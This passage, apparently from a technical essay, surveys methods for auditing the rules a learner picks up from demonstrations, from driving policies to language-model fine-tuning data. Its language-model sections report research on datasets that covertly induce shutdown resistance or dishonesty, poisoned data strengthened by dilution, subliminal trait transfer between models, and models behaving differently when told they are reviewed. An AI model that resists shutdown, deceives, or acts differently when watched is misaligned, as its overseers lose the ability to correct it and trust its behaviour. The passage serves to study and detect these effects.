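Their method also infers a rule only if every demonstration complies with it. In the stop-sign example, drivers comply with "never roll through when somebody is near" 90 percent of the time, but any one of their 40 rolling stops with somebody near would make the method reject the rule. Liu and colleagues describe soft constraints, which limit the average cost of violations instead of forbidding them. With a cost of 1 for each such rolling stop, a limit of 0.1 would fit the recordings. But someone has to choose or estimate that limit, and if it is set high enough, almost any tendency will count as a rule.

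Inferred rules also need to allow exceptions. In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) describe a system that learned two readable rules from expert trajectories in a traffic simulator, to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. They then added trajectories in which the experts left the road to avoid a pothole. Because the system penalises breaking a rule rather than forbidding it, the car could learn to leave the road at the pothole and still keep to it elsewhere. This was a single case study on a small grid, and the system could express a rule about potholes only because its vocabulary included them.

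### Where failure becomes unavoidable

Liu and colleagues describe more recent methods of constraint learning as working in rounds. The methods train a policy to earn as much reward as it can, compare the states it visits with those the demonstrators visit, and mark the states that only the policy visits as forbidden. They then retrain the policy under that constraint and repeat. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that these methods recover, at best, the set of states from which breaking the rule is already unavoidable, which generally differs from the set the demonstrators regard as forbidden.

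A driver might have only one rule, which is not to hit a wall. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it is 6 metres from the wall with no room to swerve, it has not hit the wall yet but cannot avoid it. A competent driver never gets into that state, so neither it nor a collision appears in the recordings.

The proof has two steps. First, a driver who always avoids the forbidden states must also avoid every state that leads to them unavoidably. Adding those states to the constraint therefore leaves the driver's best policies unchanged, so safe demonstrations cannot show which version the driver had in mind. Second, Qadri and colleagues consider an unconstrained policy random enough to visit every state sometimes, and a demonstrator who sometimes visits every state from which failure is still avoidable.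 For each state, the ideal score for telling the two apart is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's visit frequency to the demonstrator's. This score is infinite in the states the demonstrator never visits, which are exactly those from which failure is unavoidable.

Because real recordings will not cover every safe state and real algorithms are not ideal, Qadri and colleagues also ran an experiment with a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version of the car had a wide range of speeds and turning rates, and the other had a range less than half as wide. For each version, they learned a constraint from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and separately computed the states from which a crash was unavoidable. The obstacle was the same both times, but the less agile car had a larger region of unavoidable crashes and a larger learned constraint.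 The learned constraints matched the computed regions approximately, partly because the demonstrations left gaps. Earlier studies often used very agile simulated robots, for which the unavoidable region is hardly bigger than the obstacle, so the difference between the two was easy to miss.

An auditor could easily mistake the extra region for a norm. For example, constraint learning might show that drivers never travel at 10 metres per second within 10 metres of a stop line when a pedestrian is crossing. This could follow entirely from the rule against hitting pedestrians and the strength of the brakes, even if drivers have no separate custom of slowing down early out of courtesy.

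The result also affects whether a rule learned from one robot's demonstrations suits another. Suppose the second car brakes twice as hard and can stop in 5 metres. If it obeys the first car's constraint, it will drive too cautiously, avoiding states from which it could still stop in time. A constraint learned from a very agile robot closely matches the true forbidden states. A clumsier robot that plans ahead can use it safely, because it will work out its own stopping distance.

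Qadri and colleagues also expect a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot to make a clumsy one too cautious. That seems to be a mistake. A lorry that needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and always leaves itself enough room, never enters the states in which the car can no longer avoid crashing, so the car's constraint doesn't restrict it any further. The danger is in assuming that a lorry is safe because it satisfies the constraint. A lorry travelling at 10 metres per second 15 metres from the wall breaks no rule learned from the car, but it will crash.

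Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid. If the robots need 10, 7 and 5 metres to stop, the combined constraint would forbid only states within 5 metres of the wall. This approaches the true rule only if some of the robots are very agile, and they have not tested the method. They also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the robot's dynamics, such as whether it touched the wall.

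### Rules about order and time

At an all-way stop, drivers commonly let whoever arrived first go first. A single snapshot of the junction isn't enough to check this, because the custom depends on the order in which cars arrive. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In it, the custom can be expressed as "always, if another car arrived first, stay behind the line until it has gone."

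Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for formulas like this in trajectories. They measure how badly a trajectory violates a formula by counting the fewest moments that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy it, with later moments counting less. They then subtract the violation expected from acting at random. If a driver breaks the custom at 2 moments and random driving would break it at 8, the score is 2 − 8 = −6, ignoring the discount for later moments. Lower scores are better. A formula that is true of any behaviour, such as "The car is always either moving or not moving", scores 0, so the method does not reward it. To calculate the violation expected from random behaviour, the auditor needs a model of how each action changes the situation.

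The search also favours short formulas. It starts with 100 formulas, then recombines and alters the most promising ones for 50 generations. In one test, an agent kept trying to bring about a good state, but each attempt had only a 1 percent chance of success. When Kasenberg and Scheutz scored formulas by what happened, 18 of 20 searches favoured a contradiction that no behaviour can satisfy. When they scored formulas by the actions the agent chose, all 20 searches found the right one. Scoring by actions might also help with obligations that people often try but fail to meet, like the farmers' duty to pay.

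In another test, a robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean." The search returned simpler formulas, such as "the room is always clean", but never this one. A robot pursuing the simpler formulas would have produced the same trajectories. The search took about nine hours on average with the action-based score, although the simulated world had only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz expect the method to be unworkable for much larger worlds.

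Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, rather than a rule, from behaviour. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) compared the two approaches in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, using a simulated care robot. A patient occasionally gives or withdraws consent, and the robot should provide care only if the latest signal was consent. The robot's description of the current situation includes a signal only at the step when the patient gives it. In each of 500 trials, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In every trial, the resulting policy gave care without consent or withheld care that the patient wanted on 30 to 70 percent of steps, because a reward based on the current situation cannot depend on a signal from an earlier step.

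Kasenberg and colleagues accept that adding the patient's latest signal to the description of the situation would work, but point out that someone would have to know in advance which piece of history mattered, which is nearly the same as knowing the norm. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, though, because they showed that temporal logic can express the consent rule but did not show that their search can find it, which they expect would take a long time. Temporal logic also needs its own vocabulary, in this case terms for giving and withdrawing consent.

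Kasenberg and colleagues also searched for norms in the behaviour of agents that had none. These agents moved around a 4-by-4 grid and maximised randomly chosen rewards. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed the inferred "norms" earned nearly as much reward as the agent it had observed. The researchers count this as a success because the rules predicted the behaviour well. For an auditor, it also means that the search can return a plausible rule even when the demonstrators follow none.

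*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combines temporal logic with constraint learning. The system searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies but its own earlier policies break. It then trains a new policy to earn as much reward as possible under that formula, and repeats. In a navigation task, the true rule was to keep at least 0.2 units from red areas at all times and 0.25 from blue areas until reaching a green one. In one example, the system recovered nearly the same rule, with distances of 0.205 and 0.267. A rule about visiting three colours in order was harder to recover, and 18.5 percent of trajectories that satisfied the inferred formula broke the true one.

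Cho and colleagues also had a real robot arm insert a peg into holes tilted by up to 90 degrees, using a constraint the system had learned in simulation from holes tilted by at most 10 degrees. In simulated tests with steep holes, 63.3 percent of attempts broke the true rule at some point, though usually only slightly. These results depend on the researchers having given the system the quantities used in the true rules, such as the distance to a red area. An auditor looking for an unknown norm has to guess which quantities matter.

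### Comparing the demonstrators' rules with the learner's

A rule mined from demonstrations describes the demonstrators. To learn about the trained policy, the auditor can run it, record its trajectories and mine those for rules in the same way. The runs should start in the situations that occur in the demonstrations, in the same proportions, and the mining method should use the same vocabulary and settings for both sets of data. Otherwise, differences between the two lists of rules may come from these choices rather than from differences in behaviour.

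*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) describes a trained agent's strategies in temporal logic. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (2022) gives an example of how such descriptions change with the policy. When a robot's policy was to turn left on meeting another robot in an aisle, the method gave a probability of 0.5 that it would avoid a crash for the next ten minutes. After an expert changed the policy to turn right, the probability rose to 0.7.

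In the stop-sign example, suppose the auditor runs a cloned policy through the same 1,000 approaches, and the policy always takes its most probable action. These figures are also invented.

| Candidate rule | Demonstrators comply | Learner complies |
|---|---|---|
| Stop fully when somebody is near | 360 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Roll through when nobody is near | 540 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| Stay off the petrol station forecourt | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

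A method that rejects a rule after one violation would find only the forecourt rule in the demonstrations, but all three in the rollouts. The learner would seem to have invented two rules, when it had actually followed without exception two tendencies already present in the demonstrations. Scoring every rule from either list on both sets of trajectories is therefore better than comparing the lists. It also handles formulas that are worded differently but describe the same behaviour, like those for the vacuuming robot.

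Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, search directly for a difference without making the two lists. Their tool, PriTL, takes two groups of policies, with each policy represented by a model of the probability of moving from any state to any other. It checks temporal-logic formulas in order of length, shortest first, calculating how likely each policy is to satisfy them and looking for a probability threshold that separates the groups. If no single formula works, it tries combinations. For the policies in the table, it could return "at an empty junction, the car stops fully with a probability of at least 0.05", which is true of the demonstrators, whose probability of stopping fully is 0.10, but false of the learner, whose probability is 0.

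Roy and colleagues designed PriTL to separate its examples perfectly. If the auditor has had to estimate the demonstrators' model from recordings, a formula it finds could reflect an accident of sampling rather than a real difference. As a safeguard, the auditor can first split the demonstrators' recordings at random into two halves and compare them. A formula that separates the halves about as well as it separates the demonstrators from the learner probably reflects chance. The auditor could also look for surprising behaviour in the learner. *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) ranks formulas by how much they add to prior expectations. If the demonstrators' behaviour sets those expectations, the top formulas for the learner's rollouts would describe behaviour that the auditor would not have predicted from the recordings.

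Physical differences between the learner and its demonstrators can also make their inferred rules differ. If the engineers recorded ordinary cars and put the policy in a heavier van, failure becomes unavoidable in different states for the two vehicles. Constraint learning may then infer a wider margin before the stop line for the van, even if both follow the same rule. Running the policy in a simulation of the original car removes this difference.

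Constraint learning also supports a different conclusion when the auditor applies it to a cloned policy. Human drivers would have saved time by crossing the forecourt, so the auditor infers that something held them back. A cloned policy was never trained to save time, and may stay off the forecourt only because the recordings contain no examples of crossing it. The calculation still measures how far the policy's routes differ from those of a driver who only wants to save time, but it can't show that the policy would stay off the forecourt if the road ahead were closed.

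## Predicting what a set of text demonstrations will teach

A language model's demonstrations are example responses to prompts, so an auditor can read them before anyone trains on them. The simplest audit is to read a sample, write down each pattern as a candidate rule and count how often the responses follow it. A language model can do the same for the whole dataset. If 300 responses decline a request and 280 of them apologise, the rule "apologise whenever you decline" holds 93 percent of the time.

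Whether the data would teach this rule also depends on the starting model, meaning the model as it stands before fine-tuning. A language model gives every possible action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If apologising counts as a single action a, training pushes its score up or down in proportion to

n(a)/N − p(a)

which is the demonstrators' frequency minus the model's current probability. A starting model that already apologises in 93 percent of refusals gets no push, however striking the pattern looks to a reader. One that apologises in 20 percent gets a push of 0.73. The auditor should therefore collect the starting model's own answers to the same prompts and look for differences between the two sets.

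This comparison covers only the kinds of prompt in the dataset. The weights that produce an apology also help produce everything else the model writes, so training can change its behaviour on other subjects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists some known cases. Training on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers about unrelated matters, training on outdated bird names can make it answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and training on business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

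### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Researchers had found only dozens of datasets that teach surprising behaviours, by hand or by accident. Ye and colleagues automated the search, using three criteria. First, fine-tuning on the dataset must make a chosen behaviour more common than it was in the starting model. Second, the dataset should look natural, which a language model judges by picking which of two datasets is more like real training data. Third, the effect should be surprising, meaning that language models fail to predict it from reading the data. The criteria conflict because the easiest way to teach a behaviour is to demonstrate it openly, which makes the effect easy to predict.

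One search method evolves short descriptions of datasets. A language model writes about 150 examples from each description, and the researchers fine-tune a small model on them and keep the best-scoring descriptions for further editing. Another method trains a generator to rewrite real training responses and rewards it for examples that push the model towards the behaviour. The remaining two methods use a teacher model, instructed to have the behaviour, to write or select responses that don't mention it.

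A search can exploit errors in its judges' scoring, so Ye and colleagues had stronger models rescore the 9,119 candidates. They kept the 6,575 datasets that still raised the target behaviour. Each dataset targeted one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or condoning drunk driving. They set no final threshold for naturalness or surprise, so some of the effects are easy to predict, but not all. For example, one dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

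To test whether people could predict the effects, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and chose 64 datasets of varying difficulty. For each dataset, a participant saw ten examples, could open the rest, and picked one of the eight behaviours. Four participants failed an attention check and were excluded. The other 21 made 168 predictions, of which 63 percent were correct. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, because most datasets induced several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 86 percent of the time.

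The 86 percent overstates the model's predictive skill, because when the model missed the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets induced. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67 percent and beaten the human experts. When only the target behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57 percent and the participants 21 percent, against 12.5 percent by chance. The model evidently did find information in the data that most participants missed.

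Reading a dataset by eye is a poor way to rule out unwanted effects. Participants did about 24 points better than chance on the datasets that language models found easiest, but only 5 points better on the hardest. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, so a more patient reader might do better. But they also had a list of eight possible effects, which a real auditor would not have. When a language model made four guesses without a list, all four missed the target for 19 percent of the datasets in the whole collection.

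The effects seem to come largely from the data. Ye and colleagues found the datasets by training one small model, yet 72 percent of them also raised the target behaviour in all five other models they tried, as did 53 percent of the most surprising datasets. Some effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the training, so even someone who understood a dataset perfectly could predict only the probability of an effect.

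*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of prediction. Given a model, a dataset and a type of failure, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure significantly more common. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, and its forecaster does well above chance without running the model. The auditor should give a forecaster the full training mixture, because examples with little effect on their own can teach a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean ones, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*.

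### Forecasts from the starting model's internals

The starting model may respond to patterns in the data that no reader would notice. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to use this to forecast what training will do, a task they call Data2Behavior. Their method uses the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while processing an input. They run the starting model on each training example, record the activations at the last token in every layer, and average them over the n examples:

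h = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

They then ask the starting model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is. As it answers, they add the average to its activations a in each layer:

a′ = a + αh

The number α sets the strength of the addition, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The forecast is how often the altered model gives the answer in question.

For the main test, the researchers followed earlier work and built four datasets, each designed to instil a preference. People and language models then removed anything that seemed related to that preference. The table shows the percentage of answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, that named each favourite.

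| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o's reading of the data detected any of these preferences. The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but much too small, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction.

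Even the good forecasts may overstate how well the method would work in an audit. Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, but an auditor making a real forecast could not choose α this way because the outcome would not yet be known. The forecast depends heavily on α. With four examples from the dataset designed to instil a preference for Reagan, it fell from 17.6 percent at α = 2 to zero at α = 3, where the model began to produce nonsense. The datasets also contained only examples that carried the preference, and a realistic mixture would probably be harder to forecast from.

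The method took about 450 seconds of computing on Qwen3-14B, while training took 1,708 seconds for New York and 2,519 for the panda. At that scale, an auditor could train a copy of the model and test it instead. The time saved would matter more for a large dataset, or for someone comparing many versions of a dataset.

Persona vectors can also point to individual examples. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 and used them to screen training data, among other things. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait, such as flattery. It produces one group of responses that show the trait and another that do not, and subtracts the average activations:

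v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

The result is a direction v in activation space. Adding v to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. To score a training example, the auditor runs the model on it and measures how far the activations a extend along v, which is a·v/‖v‖.

The natural baseline for an example response is the starting model's own answer to the same prompt. With invented figures, if the example response scores 2.1 for flattery and the model's own answer scores 0.4, the example pushes the model towards flattery by 1.7. The average difference over the dataset suggests whether training will strengthen or weaken the trait, and the examples with the highest differences are the ones to read first. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in a model's pretraining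 still steered the finished chat model, so a vector extracted before fine-tuning will probably still be meaningful afterwards.

Both methods require the auditor to already suspect a particular norm. Nobody would forecast a fondness for pandas without asking about animals, and a persona vector exists only for a trait that somebody has described. Many norms also appear only when something triggers them, and averaging over all prompts can hide this. If the demonstrators flatter customers but are blunt with colleagues, the two tendencies could cancel out in the average. The auditor can check for this by averaging separately over prompts with and without the suspected trigger.

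### Criteria behind people's choices

People also shape a learner by choosing among what others have done. Tesla's labellers in Buffalo did this by deciding which clips counted as five-star driving. For language models, annotators typically see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and developers train on these preference data.

Someone who writes a demonstration can write anything, while an annotator who compares responses can only pick one of two, usually written by a model. If both apologise, the choice doesn't show whether the annotator likes apologies. If both are bad, the annotator still has to pick one. But the record of a choice includes the rejected alternative, which a demonstration leaves out.

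The two also have different effects in training. Behaviour cloning reproduces the demonstrators' frequencies, but preference training can go well beyond them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard result that the best policy is

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where p₀ is the starting model, r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose that one response in every pair has headings and annotators pick it 73 percent of the time. In the usual model of choice, that corresponds to a reward advantage of 1. A model cloned from the chosen responses would use headings 73 percent of the time. A model that starts at 50 percent and undergoes preference training with β = 0.2 would multiply its odds by e⁵, or about 148, and use them more than 99 percent of the time.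 A mild preference among annotators can thus become a nearly universal habit.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, recover such preferences without guessing them in advance. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents such a list with a few active features, then learns 32 features that capture recurring differences between responses. About four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ. The researchers keep a description only if another model can use it to predict where the feature appears in new pairs.

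These features are what the dataset can measure, because annotators can express preferences only about things that differ between responses. To find which preferences they expressed, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts each choice from a feature and the difference in length. They control for length so that a general preference for long answers isn't mistaken for a preference for whatever long answers tend to contain.

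An analysis of seven datasets found that on LMArena, where members of the public vote between chatbots, refusing the user's request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The winning response was often unsafe. Annotators for HH-RLHF, another dataset, had the opposite preference, and complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets would be training on contradictory norms.

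The researchers then tested whether the preference against refusals affected what a model learned. They reversed the choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model, which predicts people's choices. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), while its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed.

A named feature can still be the wrong explanation. In another dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The annotators probably disliked the irrelevance, but a model could learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant. The features also left some choices unexplained, achieving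 only 67 percent of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) looks for written principles that explain annotators' recorded choices between outputs. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model judges responses by a written list of principles. The inverse method starts with the choices and infers the principles. A language model proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each remaining principle predicts the recorded choices. The best ones form a "constitution". To test how well these principles explain the annotators' choices, a language model uses the constitution to predict them.

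That test needs a control, because a language model can often predict people's choices without any principles. On 65 new human judgements, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less often when it had a constitution than when it just picked the better response. When Findeis and colleagues reversed all the human choices and inferred a new constitution, that constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices well above chance. The principles contained information about the choices, but the ordinary test could not show this because GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, the sparse-autoencoder method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including the one against refusals, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

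An auditor could adapt either method to demonstrations by pairing each demonstration with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and treating the demonstration as the chosen response. The resulting features or principles would describe how the demonstrations differ from what the model already does. They would not be evidence of anyone's preferences, because nobody compared the two responses.

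### Traits that the data never mention

An auditor cannot predict what a student model will learn by reading the demonstrations when a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first showed it in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue thousands of number sequences. They fine-tune a student model on the numbers, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before. Harmful tendencies can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

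The condition in the original experiments was that teacher and student start from the same model, and a simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change t. For an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about J(x)t, where J(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

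s = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)t

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

s · t = η Σ ‖J(x)t‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if every input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from a different model, it has a different J, and the overlap can have either sign. The calculation does not guarantee that the student will come to love cats, because it covers a single small step and the movement could be tiny.

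Newer experiments show that a teacher's preference transfers much more readily when teacher and student start from the same model, but it can transfer without this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of the students favoured the animal more than any control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19 percent of the students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, pairs from the same model had no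 consistent advantage.

An auditor should therefore find out which model wrote the demonstrations. If it shares a starting model with the learner, even a thorough reading cannot rule out hidden traits, and scrambling the data may not remove them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses destroyed the signal. But Tang and colleagues generated sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared, and these still produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in one family of small models.

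Examining the starting model's internals can reveal what people reading the demonstrations miss. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces subliminal learning to a single direction in the teacher's activations, much like a persona vector. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the direction to a model given no instruction caused that model's numbers to transmit the trait.

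Hu and colleagues try to recover the teacher's instruction as text. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the true instruction makes the teacher's data more probable than any other instruction does. Searching all possible text is impractical, so they first optimise a block of numbers that takes the instruction's place, then ask the model to put it into words. They build the recovered instruction sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that make the data most probable. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while methods that searched for the text directly never did.

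The method also recovered the animal from datasets that had not changed the student's preference, so finding a trait in the data does not mean that training will transmit it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with one trait, such as a favourite colour, can also make related traits more likely in the student, and a test for the teacher's exact trait would miss these.

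## Testing the trained learner's behaviour

In the invented stop-sign recordings, other road users and blocked views nearly always occurred together. A policy cloned from these recordings may therefore have learned to stop for other road users (rule A), for blocked views (rule B) or for a mixture of the two. An auditor has to test the policy itself to find out which.

### Matched pairs

The auditor writes pairs of situations that differ only in the candidate rule's trigger, runs the learner on both and compares the results. For rule A, one situation in each pair has a pedestrian waiting 15 metres from the junction and the other has nobody. The junction, light, weather, parked vehicles, and the car's starting position and speed are the same in both. The auditor also decides beforehand what counts as a full stop. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a simulator in which a car has to stay below a speed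 threshold for a certain time before it may cross the line.

Simulators make such pairs fairly easy to build. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* uses stop-sign scenes with and without cross traffic, and the researchers insert an image of a stop sign at the roadside when a recording has no usable one. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tests a policy that learned by driving among copies of itself rather than from people. The researchers repeated the tests with the stop lines hidden from the policy and found no evidence that it had been using them.

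Paired prompts for a language model can differ by a single clause. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used pairs of chatbot instructions that kept the chatbot's role and tone the same. One version stated that every response would be reviewed, and the other stated that responses would go straight to the user. The researchers worded each clause in eight ways, which is also a useful precaution in an audit because a model may react to one particular word.

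Suppose the auditor runs the cloned driving policy on 400 matched pairs, half of them at junctions with a blocked view. These results are invented:

| | Full stop with nobody near | Rolling stop with nobody near |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop with a pedestrian near | 170 | 38 |
| Rolling stop with a pedestrian near | 12 | 180 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 50 pairs in which the policy behaved differently. If the pedestrian made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so the auditor would expect about 25 of each kind. The statistic is

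(38 − 12)² / (38 + 12) = 676/50 ≈ 13.5

A value this large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 tests, so p is about 0.0002.

An auditor who tests 50 candidate rules at the usual threshold of p = 0.05 should expect two or three false alarms even if the learner follows none of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of rules. That gives 0.05/50 = 0.001, and the result for rule A still passes. The 50 must include every rule the auditor tried, even unpromising ones left out of the final write-up.

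Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it removes the variation between junctions, which accounts for most of the total. The policy stopped in 208 of the 400 situations with a pedestrian and 182 of the 400 without one. If these had been 800 unrelated situations, the same totals would give p of about 0.07, which would not be significant even without the correction.

The pedestrian had a real but small effect, raising the rate of full stops from 45.5 to 52 percent. In the recordings, the rate was 10 percent with nobody near and 90 percent with somebody near. The policy therefore responds to something else that usually accompanies other road users. If nearly all of the 170 pairs in which it stopped both times were at junctions with a blocked view, rule B is the likely explanation. The auditor can test this with new pairs that add and remove a parked van while nobody is near.

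McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 400 pairs came from only 20 junctions, one odd junction could supply many of the 38, so the auditor should calculate the uncertainty from differences between junctions. *Alignment Forecasting* compares fine-tuned models with their starting model on the same 1,500 test scenarios, and its error bars similarly allow for related scenarios.

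The auditor should also repeat the pairs under all the conditions the rule covers. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tests a policy fine-tuned on human driving against individual rules of the UK Highway Code. The policy complied with the rule on safe speeds in every test in clear weather and on wet roads, but in only 43.6 percent of tests on ice. The paper notes that the demonstrations sometimes broke the rules. The recorded drivers may also have gone too fast on ice, or the recordings may have included too little driving on ice for the policy to learn from. The test alone can't distinguish these explanations.

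### When the learner's own actions change the situation

The easiest driving test to run is open-loop testing, which replays a recording and compares the path the policy would take at each moment with the path the human took. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that the policy never faces the consequences of its own actions in this test. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out the policy's action, updates the scene, gives the policy the new scene and repeats.

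The difference matters because small errors can take the learner into situations missing from the demonstrations. Suppose the cloned car brakes slightly late and is still moving at 6 metres per second when it is 3 metres from the line. If every recorded driver had slowed down well before that point, the policy has no example to follow, and its next action may make the error worse. If each decision had a 1 percent chance of taking the car outside the recorded situations, its chance of staying within them for 100 decisions would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A robot arm that nudges a cup out of its usual position has the same problem.

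Matching the human path closely is a poor sign of good driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems. The system whose planned paths were closest to the human ones came second to last in closed-loop driving, and across all seven, closeness to the human path did not correlate significantly with closed-loop results. Open-loop scores for collisions, staying on the road and making progress predicted closed-loop results much better, though that comparison covered only eight systems. Open-loop tests can also penalise harmless differences, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. For example, a policy that stops half a metre earlier than the recorded driver is scored as making an error, even though it followed the same custom.

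In closed-loop testing, a lack of skill can look like a learned norm. A car that rolls over the line may have learned the custom of rolling through, or it may have braked too late. To distinguish them, the auditor can start the car from positions and speeds taken from the recordings and see what it plans to do. If it plans to roll, it has probably learned the custom. If it plans a full stop from recorded positions but rolls after driving up to the junction by itself, accumulated error is the better explanation.

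Testing for customs about who goes first also requires simulated road users who react. *Lao Siji* (2026) trains and tests a driving policy in scenes reconstructed from recordings. The recorded traffic did not react to the policy's car, so if the car stopped on time but set off late, the vehicle behind could hit it.

Overall scores can hide or penalise the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Wang and colleagues explain that one scoring method for Bench2Drive, a popular closed-loop benchmark, multiplies a system's score by 0.7 each time it drives too slowly. The score therefore depends on a norm about how long a car may reasonably wait. An auditor should record stops, speeds and waiting times instead of relying on the overall score.

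Matched pairs still work in a closed loop, but the two runs match only at the start. Once the car brakes for the pedestrian in one run, its speed and timing also differ from those in the other. The auditor should therefore choose in advance one outcome to measure in each run, such as whether the car stopped before the line, and treat everything that happens along the way as part of the trigger's effect.

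### When a behaviour never appears

Suppose the policy stays off the petrol station forecourt in all 400 test runs. It may still cross the forecourt occasionally. If it does so with probability p on each run, the probability of seeing no crossings in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 400 runs, the limit is about 0.75 percent. If a fleet made 100,000 approaches a day to junctions like this one, a test with no crossings would still be consistent with up to 750 crossings a day.

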